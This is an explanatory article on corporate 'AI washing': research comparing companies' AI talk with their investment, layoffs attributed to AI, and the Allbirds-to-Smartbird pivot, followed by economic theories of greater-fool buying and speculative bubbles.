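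This fits the idea that executives talk up AI when they stand to gain from it. But delta is measured in dollars, so executives with high deltas tend to run more valuable companies, and ChatGPT may simply have given those companies more to discuss. Li adjusted for size, but that doesn't solve the problem if ChatGPT's release affected large companies differently. The poster's finding that smaller companies were more likely to engage in AI washing also fits poorly with an explanation based on executives who usually run large ones.

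The poster also looks at a time when the company itself benefits from a high share price, the week before it sells new shares. On earnings calls held in that week, companies talked much more about AI without having more AI staff, and investors rewarded the talk about seven times as much as at other times. If that means a gain of 1.4%, the company with $2 shares could raise $10 million by issuing about 69,000 fewer shares out of 5 million. The pattern could also be innocent, because a company raising money for an AI project would naturally describe the project first and hire after the money arrives.

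Competition may also push managers to exaggerate. *Caught up in the AI rat race*, a study that ranks companies by their claimed and actual AI investment, reports that pressure from technological peers leads companies to overstate their investment. Michael Ni, an analyst quoted in The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame*, argues that chief executives have to show investors they are not falling behind.

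### Evidence from China

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* applies a similar test to about 2,300 Chinese listed companies between 2018 and mid-2025, excluding finance and information technology services. Its talk score multiplies the density of AI terms in company documents by an exaggeration factor, which an AI model sets by judging whether the charts and slides contain technical substance or only decoration. As in Li's study, companies that talked more tended to invest more, but an increase in a company's talk did not predict an increase in its own investment. Among companies that had trouble raising money, heavier talk was followed by slightly less investment.

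But the investment index is not specific to AI. It combines the share of patents that are for inventions, spending on software and similar assets, and the share of pay that goes to research staff. A company that shifted its research budget from batteries to AI might show no change in the index.

The study classes 12.4% of company-quarters as AI washing, meaning that talk was in the top 30% for the industry and investment over the next year was below the median. That proportion is a poor measure of how common exaggeration is, because about 15% of cases would meet both conditions by chance if talk and investment were unrelated.

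The share price results resemble Li's but are larger. An increase of one standard deviation in talk was associated with a gain of about 1.2% over the seven days around an earnings announcement. At the companies classed as washing, the same increase was associated with a loss of about 7% after 180 days. The paper describes gains lasting three to six months and a reversal after six to twelve, but it reports results only for the seven-day and 180-day periods. Those results support an early gain and a later fall, but they don't establish that timetable. The paper also shares Li's problem of using later investment to decide which companies were washing.

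Another paper by the same researchers gives reason for some caution. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) says Li's measures came from annual reports, research spending and patent counts, but Li used earnings calls and résumés. The conference paper *Speculation in the Age of AI* provides independent support for a temporary gain. It uses its own measure of the gap between talk and effort and finds that companies with a wide gap were overvalued for about three quarters.

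### What companies report doing with AI

Official filings offer a different check, because companies can state in them that a system is already in use. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examines about 33,000 filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500. A passage counted as "operational" only if it named an AI technology and an application, and said the company was already using the technology. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would qualify, but a plan to build such a system would not.

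| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Operational share | 25.8% | 13.5% |

Reports of actual AI use more than tripled, but other AI passages increased much faster, so the share reporting actual use fell. That share also fell in annual reports alone. The classification software missed almost half of the passages reporting actual use, so Karasan corrected the totals using a hand-checked sample of 1,000.

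Nearly all the relative growth was in general or unclear statements, which include warnings about AI risks as well as vague enthusiasm. Passages about plans fell slightly, from 7.0% to 6.0% of the total, and those about pilot projects almost disappeared, so unkept promises do not account for the growth. In earnings calls, by contrast, the St. Louis Fed found that nearly all sentences linking AI to productivity are about the future.

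Some companies may have talked about AI before they reported using it. AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings in 2023, while operational passages stayed at about 9. Operational passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Karasan did not test whether the same companies accounted for both increases, and the reports of AI use are the companies' own claims.

Spending is harder to fake, so some studies compare it with what companies say about AI. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, October 2024) found no rise in capital and research spending to match executives' growing AI talk. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) found a change by 2025. It classed listed US companies as "AI-positive" if they spoke about AI often and favourably on their calls. In the first three quarters of 2025, total investment by these companies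 grew about 25 percentage points faster than total investment by the rest.

A few giants account for most of that difference. AI-positive companies increased their investment in buildings and equipment by 11% in 2025, and the largest companies contributed 10 of those 11 percentage points. Most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many other AI-positive companies did not raise investment much. They may still have used AI, since they can rent computing power from the giants, and rent does not count as investment in equipment.

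### Layoffs attributed to AI

A company can also present job cuts as evidence of an AI strategy. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the layoffs US employers announce and the reasons they give. According to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the count, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. That was 21% of all cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

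Total layoffs, by contrast, fell 41% to 692,510, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), partly because government cuts had been unusually heavy in 2025. Excluding government, total cuts fell by about 23%, while AI's share rose from roughly 6% to 21%, assuming that government employers blamed AI for few of their cuts. This pattern would appear if companies were relabelling other layoffs as AI layoffs, but also if AI really replaced workers in a year when other causes of layoffs eased.

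*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. The motive is easy to see, since attributing cuts to AI suggests progress rather than the trouble implied by weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (October 2026) questioned whether labour data supported employers' explanations, and included advice that a company's plan should name the work AI will change.

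Some recent announcements come closer to that standard. Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which at least identifies a group of workers and a date. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too, and were tying it to long-term plans for how work gets done. These are still plans, and the jobs could disappear for other reasons before 2030.

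There is evidence beyond company announcements that AI reduces some employment. 中财网 mentions research showing that large companies that adopted AI laid off relatively more people and that younger workers were hit harder, but that AI had not caused mass unemployment. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites declines of up to 16% in early-career employment in exposed occupations, and describes companies freezing hiring instead of dismissing staff. If so, a count of announced layoffs misses much of AI's effect, because it leaves out the vacancies that companies never fill.

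The evidence on share prices is limited. *Attention Asymmetry* reports that investors often respond well to cuts framed as part of an AI strategy. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) notes early reports that shares rose after layoffs, but cites a later study in which just over half (56%) of companies that cut staff saw their shares fall over the following months. That figure covers staff cuts in general and isn't compared with the wider market, so it can't show whether blaming AI helped or hurt.

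### Do the projects pay?

Companies could exaggerate their AI work and still run projects that earn more than they cost. So far, gains from AI are hard to find in broad statistics. The St. Louis Fed reports that US productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. This measures output per unit of labour and capital combined, adjusted for how intensively companies use them. A modest benefit could easily go unnoticed in that figure. About a third of large US companies were using AI in early 2026, according to a government survey that Kalyani and Li cite. If each became 1% more productive, overall productivity would rise by at most a third of 1%.

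Surveys of companies give more direct evidence. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites an analysis from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which over 80% of companies reported no measurable productivity gain from AI. But a company that gave a few employees a chatbot last year would also report no gain, so the figure is weak evidence about well-chosen, well-funded projects.

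Results seem to vary greatly with the task. According to State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls*, an unsigned web page and so a weak source, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. The page says Goldman Sachs did find a median gain of about 30% in customer support and software development among companies that measured it. Evidence about software also goes out of date quickly. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* cites a trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI coding tools, but the tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is a poor guide to a project starting in late 2026.

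The asset manager Mirova reports in a summary that companies' cost of goods sold fell by 23% relative to sales in the year after they disclosed using AI. For a company whose costs were 60% of sales, that would mean a drop to about 46%. AI alone is unlikely to have caused such a large drop within a year, so these companies probably differed from others in ways unrelated to AI.

The evidence doesn't show that company AI projects are worthless, or that a typical one is profitable. It also suggests that most managers would be foolish to ignore a project's value for the sake of the announcement. If the trucking company is worth $20 million and its managers talk up AI enough to raise the share price by 0.25%, its market value rises by $50,000. Buying the $1 million route-planning software that saves $3 million would add $2 million, 40 times as much, while spending $10 million on the system that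 saves only $4 million would lose $6 million. At ordinary companies, then, the reward is large enough to encourage a few sentences about AI on an earnings call but far too small to justify a wasteful project, though that calculation changes if an announcement can triple the share price.

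## What happens when a failing company turns itself into an AI company?

On April 15, 2026, the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it would start supplying computing power for AI. Its shares rose 582% that day, more than two thousand times the 0.25% gain that Li associated with heavier talk about AI at ordinary companies.

### From wool shoes to AI servers

Allbirds made wool sneakers that were once fashionable in Silicon Valley. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*. By early 2026 the business was failing. Smartbird's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's second-quarter report under its new name, implies that first-quarter shoe sales were $22.3 million, down 30% from a year earlier. On March 29 Allbirds agreed to sell the shoe business to an affiliate of American Exchange Group, a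 brand management company, for $39 million. That was roughly 1% of Allbirds' peak valuation, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute*.

On April 14, Allbirds shares stood at $2.49, valuing the company at about $22 million. That was close to what the sale would leave for its owners. The buyer eventually paid $40.7 million, of which $19.7 million repaid a lender, leaving $21 million, or about $2.40 a share. The comparison is rough because the company also had other cash and bills, but investors seem to have priced Allbirds as a company about to shut. According to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026), it was days away from closing for good.

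Also on April 14, Allbirds signed an agreement with an investor to borrow up to $50 million through convertible notes. The next day it announced that it would call itself NewBird AI, rent out graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and eventually become a full cloud provider. It also asked shareholders to remove environmental conservation from its corporate charter. *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026) points out that Allbirds had never sold an AI product and had no experience of buying GPUs or running data centres.

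Allbirds' share price rose 582% to about $16.99, which took the company's market value to about $149 million. S&P Global's *Investors question whether Allbirds Inc. has become the market's latest "Meme-Stock"* (2026) describes $16.99 as the highest price during trading, but it matches the closing price on April 15. The data site MarketBeat lists a one-year high of $24.31, so the shares briefly traded at almost ten times the previous day's price.

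The $50 million financing alone could not justify the extra $127 million of market value. Borrowing adds as much debt as cash, so a company's owners are no richer until it invests the money at a profit. For the increase to make sense, investors had to expect an AI business that did not yet exist to earn $127 million more than it cost.

The price soon fell, though it jumped again in June.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
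|---|---|---|
| April 14 | $2.49 | Allbirds signed the loan agreement |
| April 15 | $16.99 | It announced the AI plan |
| Late April | $7.02 | The first excitement had passed |
| June 3 | $4.10 | The sale of the shoe business was about to close |
| October 2 | $3.37 | Smartbird had published its strategy in August |
| October 28 | $2.14 | |

The last two prices come from Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Short Volume* and *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt*, and the June price comes from MarketBeat's *Allbirds (BIRD) Short Interest Ratio & Short Volume*.

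### When the company sold its shares

Between April 28 and June 30 the company sold 2,590,758 new shares through an at-the-market offering. It received $15.4 million after costs, or about $5.96 a share. To raise as much at the old price of $2.49, it would have needed to sell 6.2 million shares, and the existing owners would have given up 41% of the company instead of 23%.

The higher price may also have made a sale of this size possible. If the programme ran on Form S-3, as most do, the one-third limit would have capped sales at about $5 million a year at the old price of $2.49, when the roughly 6.1 million tradable shares held by outside investors were worth $15 million. At $16.99 those shares were worth $103 million, above the $75 million at which the limit stops applying.

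Allbirds' accounts don't show that it sold shares into the April surge after announcing its AI plan. The company already had an at-the-market programme with another broker, dating from June 2025, but sold nothing through it in the first half of 2026. At the closing price on April 15, the same 2.6 million shares would have been worth $44 million, though selling so many at once would have pushed the price down. The company may have lacked its lender's permission to sell, or its lawyers may have advised it to wait.

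Smartbird's share counts suggest that most of the selling came in June. The company began the second quarter with 8.76 million shares and ended it with 11.81 million, yet the average over the quarter's 91 days was only 9.16 million. The new shares can therefore have existed for only a short part of the quarter. If they account for the whole rise in the average, they had been outstanding for about 14 days by June 30:

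(9,164,890 − 8,761,226) ÷ 2,590,758 × 91 = 14.2

Some of the rise must come from shares issued to employees, so the true figure is probably lower. This puts the average sale in mid-June or later.

In that period, the company closed the sale of its shoe business on June 9 and raised the limit on its share sales from $50 million to $98.1 million on June 11. On June 17 it announced the name Smartbird, a new chief executive and a doubling of the convertible note agreement to $100 million. Constantin reports that the shares rose more than 50% that morning before falling back. A 50% rise from the early June price of about $4 would be roughly $6, which is consistent with the average of $5.96. The evidence is indirect, but the second announcement probably brought in more money than the first.

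After selling shares, notes and its shoe business, the company had $37.4 million in cash at the end of June. In its first-quarter report, it had disclosed substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business for another year. In its second-quarter report, it stated that the new money, cost cuts and the AI strategy had alleviated that doubt.

### What shareholders and executives gained

How much shareholders gained or lost depended almost entirely on when they bought and sold. In August, Smartbird declared a special dividend of $0.31 a share for investors who owned shares on June 25. The dividend and the October 28 share price of $2.14 add up to $2.45.

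| Investor who held until October 28 | Price paid | Value with dividend | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner from before the announcement | $2.49 | $2.45 | −2% |
| Buyer at the close on April 15 | $16.99 | $2.45 | −86% |
| Buyer of the company's new shares, on average | About $5.96 | $2.45 at most | −59% or worse |

The dividend came from the sale of the shoe business, not from the AI plan. Smartbird's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) also raised the possibility of another payment from the remaining proceeds. The shareholders who did well sold during the rise. Even in late April they could get $7.02 a share, almost three times the price before the announcement.

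There is little evidence that the executives who launched the plan took advantage of the rise in the share price to sell stock. Simply Wall St's *Smartbird Ownership* lists no insider sales in April. On June 2 Joe Vernachio, then the chief executive, sold $15,007 of shares, and Annie Mitchell, the chief financial officer, sold $7,174. Both had made sales of similar size in March 2026, December 2025 and September 2025, so these look routine. Vernachio left later in June, when the company no longer had its shoe business.

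Some employees or former employees may have done better. Holders exercised 37,419 options in the second quarter, at an average exercise price of $1.48, after exercising none in the first. If they had sold the shares at the April 15 close, they would have made about $580,000 in total. Smartbird's filing doesn't identify these holders or say when they exercised their options. Most holders did worse, since the options still outstanding in June had an average exercise price of about $75.

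The largest award went to Nadia Carlsten, the new chief executive, who had no part in the April announcement. It gave Carlsten the right to 1,532,379 shares, or 13% of the shares then outstanding. A sixth vested immediately, and the rest vest in equal quarterly portions over four years. The company's awards in the first half of the year had an average value of $5.97 a share when granted, and at that value Carlsten's would be worth about $9 million. At a share price of $2.14, it was worth $3.3 million, including about $550,000 for the portion that vested immediately. A 1% rise from that price would add about $33,000 to the award's value (its delta), so Carlsten has a good reason to want the share price to recover, whether through profits or publicity.

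Lawyers and other advisers earned money regardless of the share price. Overheads in the continuing business doubled to $10.7 million in the second quarter, which the company attributed mainly to legal and other outside services, stock pay and the costs of the new business.

### What the lender and the short sellers gained

The buyer of the convertible notes took much less risk than the shareholders. By the end of June it had paid about $7.8 million for notes with a principal of $8.25 million, a 5% discount. The notes pay 12% interest a year and have first claim on all the company's assets. If Smartbird repays them after two years, the buyer will earn about 15% a year without converting any into shares.

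The lender also has rights that an ordinary lender lacks. It may appoint the company's chief operating officer and take at least 55% of certain later financings. It can lend a further $91.75 million if it likes the prospects, but is not obliged to. The $50 million and later $100 million of financing reported in headlines were therefore the most the lender might choose to lend.

The right to convert seems to have been worth little so far. Smartbird estimated the value of the notes at $8.2 million on June 30, about the same as their principal. The number of shares had barely changed by August 10, so the lender had not converted a significant amount. The company has set aside 2.8 million shares for conversion. At $2.14 each, they would be worth $6.1 million, less than the company owes the lender, though the conversion price can change.

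Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Anyone who was short on the morning of April 15 faced a large and sudden loss. Equibles lists 432,322 shares sold short in the count for that day. Trades in American shares take a day to settle, so this count should mostly reflect positions taken before the announcement. If those short sellers had all sold at $2.49 and bought back at $16.99, they would have lost about $6.3 million. Those who could bear the losses and kept their positions until October roughly broke even, before the cost of borrowing the shares.

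Other traders then bet that the price would fall. The number of shares sold short rose by 676,430 in the second half of April. If those sellers received an average of $10 a share (an assumed figure between the April 15 close and the late April price) and bought back at about $4 in early June, they made roughly $4 million before borrowing fees. Scarce shares can be expensive to borrow, so their actual profit was probably smaller.

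### What Smartbird has built

The company's second-quarter filing shows that it had one customer, although Constantin reported on June 17 that it had none and had built no infrastructure. In April the company bought servers with Nvidia GPUs for about $2.8 million, and on April 19, four days after the announcement, it leased them to an American customer for three years. On the same day it received almost exactly the price of the servers from the first convertible note.

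The lease is real business, but it is small and closer to equipment finance than to running a cloud. The customer will pay about $3.7 million in total, including the price of buying the servers at the end, so over three years Smartbird will earn about $0.9 million more than the servers cost. Accounting rules for this kind of lease let the company record the servers' full value as revenue immediately. Smartbird therefore reported $2.8 million of revenue and $2.8 million of costs, and its only profit on the transaction was $79,000 of interest. The second quarter's overheads were more than a hundred times the lease's average quarterly profit, though some of them came from the change of business and shouldn't recur.

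In a letter to shareholders, filed with Smartbird's *Form 8-K* (2026) on August 19, Carlsten described a more specific plan than the one in April. Smartbird would design, buy and operate dedicated computing systems for organizations that want more control than a shared cloud gives them, such as drug companies, banks and governments. It would buy equipment only when it had a customer, so a lack of data centres is partly a deliberate way to avoid losses and only weak evidence that the plan has failed. Carlsten also has relevant experience, having run the Danish Centre for AI Innovation and launched Denmark's first AI supercomputer there. But Carlsten named no customers in the letter and gave no figures for computing capacity installed or under contract.

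Carlsten also wrote that the company had access to more than $200 million of capital. The sum appears to combine $37 million in cash, the $92 million that the lender may choose to provide and about $82 million of shares that the company has permission to sell. Only the cash was certain. The whole company was worth $25 million in late October, so raising another $82 million would mean selling shares worth more than three times its market value.

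Smartbird is much blunter in the risk section of its quarterly report, where it calls the AI business "highly speculative, uncertain, unproven and subject to change". It also warns that the share price may reflect speculation, media attention and the small number of tradable shares. Investors who read the filing were clearly warned, but the warnings don't show that managers expect to fail, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk.

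### Why tiny companies move most

A $50 million plan is more than twice the value of a $22 million company, but only a quarter of 1% of the value of a $20 billion company. Even without speculation, a change of business should therefore move a tiny company's shares by a larger percentage.

A small supply of tradable shares makes the price move more. Allbirds had roughly 6.1 million of them, worth about $15 million before the announcement, so 10,000 people wanting $1,500 worth each would have been enough to account for them all. Most owners don't sell as soon as the price starts to rise, so buyers have to bid it up until enough of them do. According to MarketBeat's report on mid-April short positions, an average of 28 million shares traded each day, more than four times the number available, so many buyers must have been selling again within hours.

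A rising price can also force short sellers to buy. Their losses grow as the price rises, and their brokers may demand more money or close their positions. This buying pushes the price up further, which puts pressure on the remaining short sellers. Traders call this a short squeeze. Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* attributes part of the April surge to a short squeeze because short sellers had shorted almost a fifth of the stock.

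That figure seems to be out of date. Short sellers held 1,041,526 shares at the end of March, about 17% of those available to trade, but had bought back more than half of them by the mid-April count. They may have thought there was little left to gain once the shoe business had a buyer. Consistent with the lower count, S&P Global reported that 5.08% of the company's shares, or about 445,000, were on loan before the surge. That rose to 13.56% within days as new short sellers arrived. A squeeze may have added to the early rise, but short sellers had too few shares to buy back to account for much of that day's trading, in which many millions of shares changed hands.

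Attention from amateur investors is a better explanation. Stocktwits, a social network for traders, reported that the number of users following Allbirds had risen by more than 60% in 24 hours, and classed their mood as "extremely bullish". Users discussed the small supply of shares and the chance of squeezing short sellers, and one compared Allbirds to GameStop, the video game retailer whose shares soared in a similar frenzy in 2021. Some of these buyers were evidently thinking more about what other traders would do than about the business of renting out GPUs.

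### Earlier waves of renaming

Companies also changed their names during the internet boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares had abnormal returns averaging 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot, so investors seem to have been paying for the name.

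The gains did not reverse during the study period, but that period ended before internet shares crashed in 2000, so the study does not show that a new name creates lasting value. Some of the same researchers later found that, in the years after the crash, companies that removed "dot-com" from their names gained about 64% over the 60 days around the change.

Blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, produced a similar wave in 2017 and 2018. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) examined the first 8-K filings in which companies mentioned blockchain. Share prices jumped when companies made speculative filings, which described vague future plans, and then fell back over the following weeks. *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* (Autore, Clarke and Jiang, 2021) found that share prices initially rose by an average of about 13% on news of blockchain investments.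 They later fell back, though only a little when the project was credible.

Like Li's results for AI talk without hiring, this suggests that investors can eventually tell good projects from bad ones. But a company can sell its shares within a few weeks, while investors are still confused.

The best-known blockchain case is Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a small drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017. Its shares rose as much as 500%, and Nasdaq delisted them within months, as Wahba recounts. The planned blockchain business never started operating. In 2021 the SEC revoked the registration of the company's shares and charged three people with trading on inside information before the announcement. Smartbird has already done better than Long Blockchain, with a paying customer, an experienced chief executive and cash in the bank.

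The evidence on AI renamings so far consists mostly of individual cases, which journalists cover because the price moves are spectacular. A company that adds "AI" to its name without any effect on its shares rarely makes the news. The 582% rise at Allbirds is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a typical renaming. The averages from earlier booms, 74% and 13%, are probably more useful, though the AI boom may differ from both.

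A tiny company's AI announcement can also affect the share prices of much larger companies. In early 2026 Algorhythm, which used to sell karaoke machines, announced that its AI software let freight companies handle several times as many loads without a matching increase in staff. Shares in large logistics companies fell. Investors were already nervous about which industries AI would disrupt, and the announcement apparently led some of them to sell.

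### When a pivot is a sensible gamble

Owners of a failing company can benefit from a gamble that loses money on average. Suppose the invented trucking company has assets worth $20 million but owes a bank $25 million. If it closes now, the bank gets $20 million and the owners get nothing. The company could instead spend its assets on an AI business that has a 10% chance of being worth $75 million and a 90% chance of being worth $10 million.

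| | Close now | Average result of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $20 million | $16.5 million |
| The bank receives | $20 million | $11.5 million |
| The owners receive | $0 | $5 million |

The gamble destroys $3.5 million of value on average, but the owners should still want it. They keep $50 million if it works and lose nothing if it fails, because their stake is already worth nothing. The bank bears the losses, so lenders usually insist on a veto over such plans.

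Allbirds was in a different position. Its lender had to approve the new notes and was then repaid in full when the shoe business was sold. The owners had something to lose, because without the AI plan they might have shared much of the $21 million left from the sale. Instead, they received $3.6 million as the special dividend, and most of the rest stayed in the company to pay for the new business.

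Investors who bought new shares at around $6 paid for most of the company's losses, while the original owners kept a stake in whatever Smartbird might become. At the end of March the company's assets exceeded its debts by $16.3 million, or $1.86 a share. It lost $16.4 million in the second quarter, yet net assets per share rose slightly, to $1.91 at the end of June. Without the $15.4 million from selling new shares, the figure would have been about $0.77. That comparison isn't quite fair, since a company that was simply closing would have spent less on lawyers and executives.

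## Why would anyone buy shares they think are overpriced?

Some Allbirds buyers seem to have paid more for shares than they thought the shares were worth, hoping to sell them to someone who would pay still more. Traders call this greater-fool buying. Someone who thinks a share is worth $2 can make a dollar by buying it at $6 if another person will pay $7 tomorrow.

If investors behave this way, a company only has to convince them that other people will be excited about its AI plan, not that the plan is good. But the simplest economic theory implies that greater-fool buying should never start.

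### The argument against greater fools

Suppose the invented trucking company's shares trade at $6, and everyone knows that an audit on Friday will prove they are worth $2. Anyone who buys on Thursday will have to sell at $2, so nobody will pay more than $2 on Thursday. Wednesday's traders can work this out, so they won't pay more than $2 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the price should drop to $2 at once. Economists call this backward induction.

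The argument holds only if traders are sensible, know that the others are sensible, know that the others know it, and so on. Everyone in a market might realise that a share is overpriced but still believe that some of the others haven't noticed. In that case, Wednesday's buyer has somebody to sell to.

The argument also assumes that traders agree on what the share is worth. In practice, they often draw different conclusions from the same facts, and this disagreement alone can push the price above what any of them thinks the share is worth.

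### Paying for the right to resell

In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) call investors speculative if they would pay more for a share they can resell than for the same share if they had to keep it forever.

Two groups of investors both think a share is worth $100 today. Each group has many members with plenty of money. Tomorrow they will interpret some news differently, and one group will value the share at $120 and the other at $80. Each group is equally likely to be the optimistic one. Nobody can sell the share short. To keep things simple, there is no interest and the investors don't mind risk.

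Whichever group turns out to be optimistic tomorrow will compete for the share and bid it up to $120. An investor who buys today can therefore expect the share to reach that price.

| | Optimist tomorrow | Pessimist tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the investor must keep the share | $120 | $80 | $100 |
| Value if the investor can sell it | $120 (keeps it) | $120 (sells it) | $120 |

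The share will be worth $120 to its owner either way, so competition pushes today's price to $120. The extra $20 is the value of being able to resell. Half the time, the owner will turn pessimistic and sell the share for $40 more than they then think it is worth, which adds $20 on average.

No one in this example is too optimistic on average, because tomorrow's two valuations still average $100. Each investor expects that, if they disagree, the other will be wrong. If $100 is the right value on average, the person who ends up holding the share loses $20 on average, and the first seller, which can be the company itself, gains $20.

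The premium depends on how much investors' opinions change. In a similar example in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong 2013), only one of the two investors changes their opinion. Both value the asset at $50 at the start, but its price is $57.50, a premium of $7.50.

In Harrison and Kreps' own example, a share pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period, and two groups of investors disagree about how likely the next dividend is. One group always values the share more highly, at $1.45 after a period without a dividend and $1.91 after a period with one. The equilibrium prices are about $1.85 and $2.08, more than either group would pay if it had to keep the share. After a period without a dividend, the other group buys, even though it values the share less, because it expects a dividend soon and knows that the first group will take that dividend as a sign of more to come.

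### Why opinions keep diverging

Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, trace the disagreement to overconfidence. In their model, two groups see the same information, but each trusts a different part of it too much. When new information makes one group more optimistic than the other, that group buys the shares. Later the other group becomes more optimistic and buys them back. Each buyer can resell to the other group, and so can the next buyer, so the price includes the value of a whole series of possible sales. Small disagreements can therefore produce a large premium and very heavy trading.

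There is good evidence that people are overconfident in this way. Xiong cites a survey in which chief financial officers gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return. The actual return fell within those ranges only 33% of the time.

The theory is one explanation of why publicity could raise a share price without persuading anyone of anything in particular. Scheinkman and Xiong suggest that a company that changes its name attracts analysts and journalists, whose coverage gives overconfident investors more information to disagree about. A new technology also leads to more disagreement, because nobody has much experience to judge it by. Making trading more expensive would not reduce the overpricing much. In one of their calculations, a tax of just over 1% on trades shrank it by only about a tenth.

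### What keeps short sellers away

Short selling would remove most of the premium in the $100 example. Tomorrow's pessimists, who think the share is worth $80, could borrow shares and sell them at $120. Their selling would push the price down towards $100, so today's buyers could no longer expect to resell at $120. The resale theory therefore applies best where short selling is difficult, though Xiong notes that short selling only has to cost more or carry more risk than buying.

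Selling a share short usually carries more risk than buying it. Someone who buys a share at $6 can lose at most $6, but someone who sells it short at $6 loses $14 if it rises to $20. Short sellers can lose money even when they are right about a company's value, as those who shorted Allbirds found.

The clearest case of short selling failing to correct a price comes from the internet boom. In early 2000, 3Com sold the public 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld organisers. Investors bid Palm's shares so high that the 95% 3Com still owned was worth $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com. At those prices, the rest of 3Com's business was worth less than nothing. A trader could apparently have made an almost certain profit by buying 3Com and selling Palm short, but very few Palm shares were available to borrow. As Xiong recounts, short positions grew from less than 20% of Palm's tradable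 shares in March 2000 to almost 150% in July (traders can borrow and sell the same share more than once), and the gap gradually closed.

Palm also shows why the number of tradable shares matters. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) models investors who will take on only so much risk. When a company has few tradable shares, the most optimistic investors can hold them all, and the price reflects their opinion. As more shares become tradable, less optimistic investors must hold some too, and they will do so only at a lower price. This fits the collapse of internet shares in 2000, when many insiders became free to sell, though several other things went wrong for those companies at about the same time.

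Xiong also reviews broader evidence that shares on which analysts' profit forecasts differed widely later earned significantly lower returns than similar shares on which analysts agreed. This is what one would expect if optimists set the price and pessimists mostly stay out of the market.

Trading in Chinese put warrants comes close to proving that people will pay for something they could easily find out is worthless. Eighteen companies issued these warrants between 2005 and 2008. They gave the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price, but share prices then rose so far that most of the warrants were almost certain to expire unused. Even so, the average warrant changed hands more than three times a day while it was practically worthless, and one sold for more than it could ever pay out. China banned short selling of the warrants, so traders who thought they were overpriced couldn't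 bet against them that way. We can't tell from the prices what the buyers were thinking, however. Many were new to investing, and some may not have understood what they owned.

### How professionals ride a bubble

Large investment funds employ people to spot overpriced shares, and can usually borrow those shares to bet against them. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) argues that these funds may still prefer to buy, because no single fund can bring the price down and each one earns money while it waits for the price to fall.

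In their model, a share price first rises for good reasons and then, at some unknown moment, rises above the share's value. Enthusiastic amateurs keep buying. Professionals notice the overpricing one after another, and none knows whether they noticed early or late. The price collapses once enough of them have sold.

Suppose 100 funds own an overpriced share, and each day one more of them notices that it is overpriced. Each fund sells 90 days after noticing, and the price crashes once 60 have sold. The sixtieth fund notices on day 60 and sells on day 150, causing the crash. Every fund has known since day 100 that the share is overpriced, yet the price has kept rising for another 50 days. Backward induction fails because a fund that has just noticed could be the first or the hundredth to do so, so it can't work out when the others will sell.

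The length of the wait comes from a comparison that each fund makes continuously. A fund should stay invested as long as

chance of a crash < extra growth ÷ share of the price lost in a crash

If the share gains 3% a month more than cash would, and a crash would cut its price by 30%, holding it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 10%. If a crash would halve the price, the limit drops to 6%. Funds therefore tolerate less risk of a crash as the overpricing grows. News can also set off a crash out of proportion to its importance, because everyone sees it at the same time.

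The model relies on amateurs who keep buying, and on a price that doesn't react to sales until a certain number of funds have sold. Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, lists both among the usual criticisms of such theories and builds a version in which all the traders are rational. Greater-fool buying can therefore occur in theory even when every trader is rational, although someone must still be holding the shares when the price falls.

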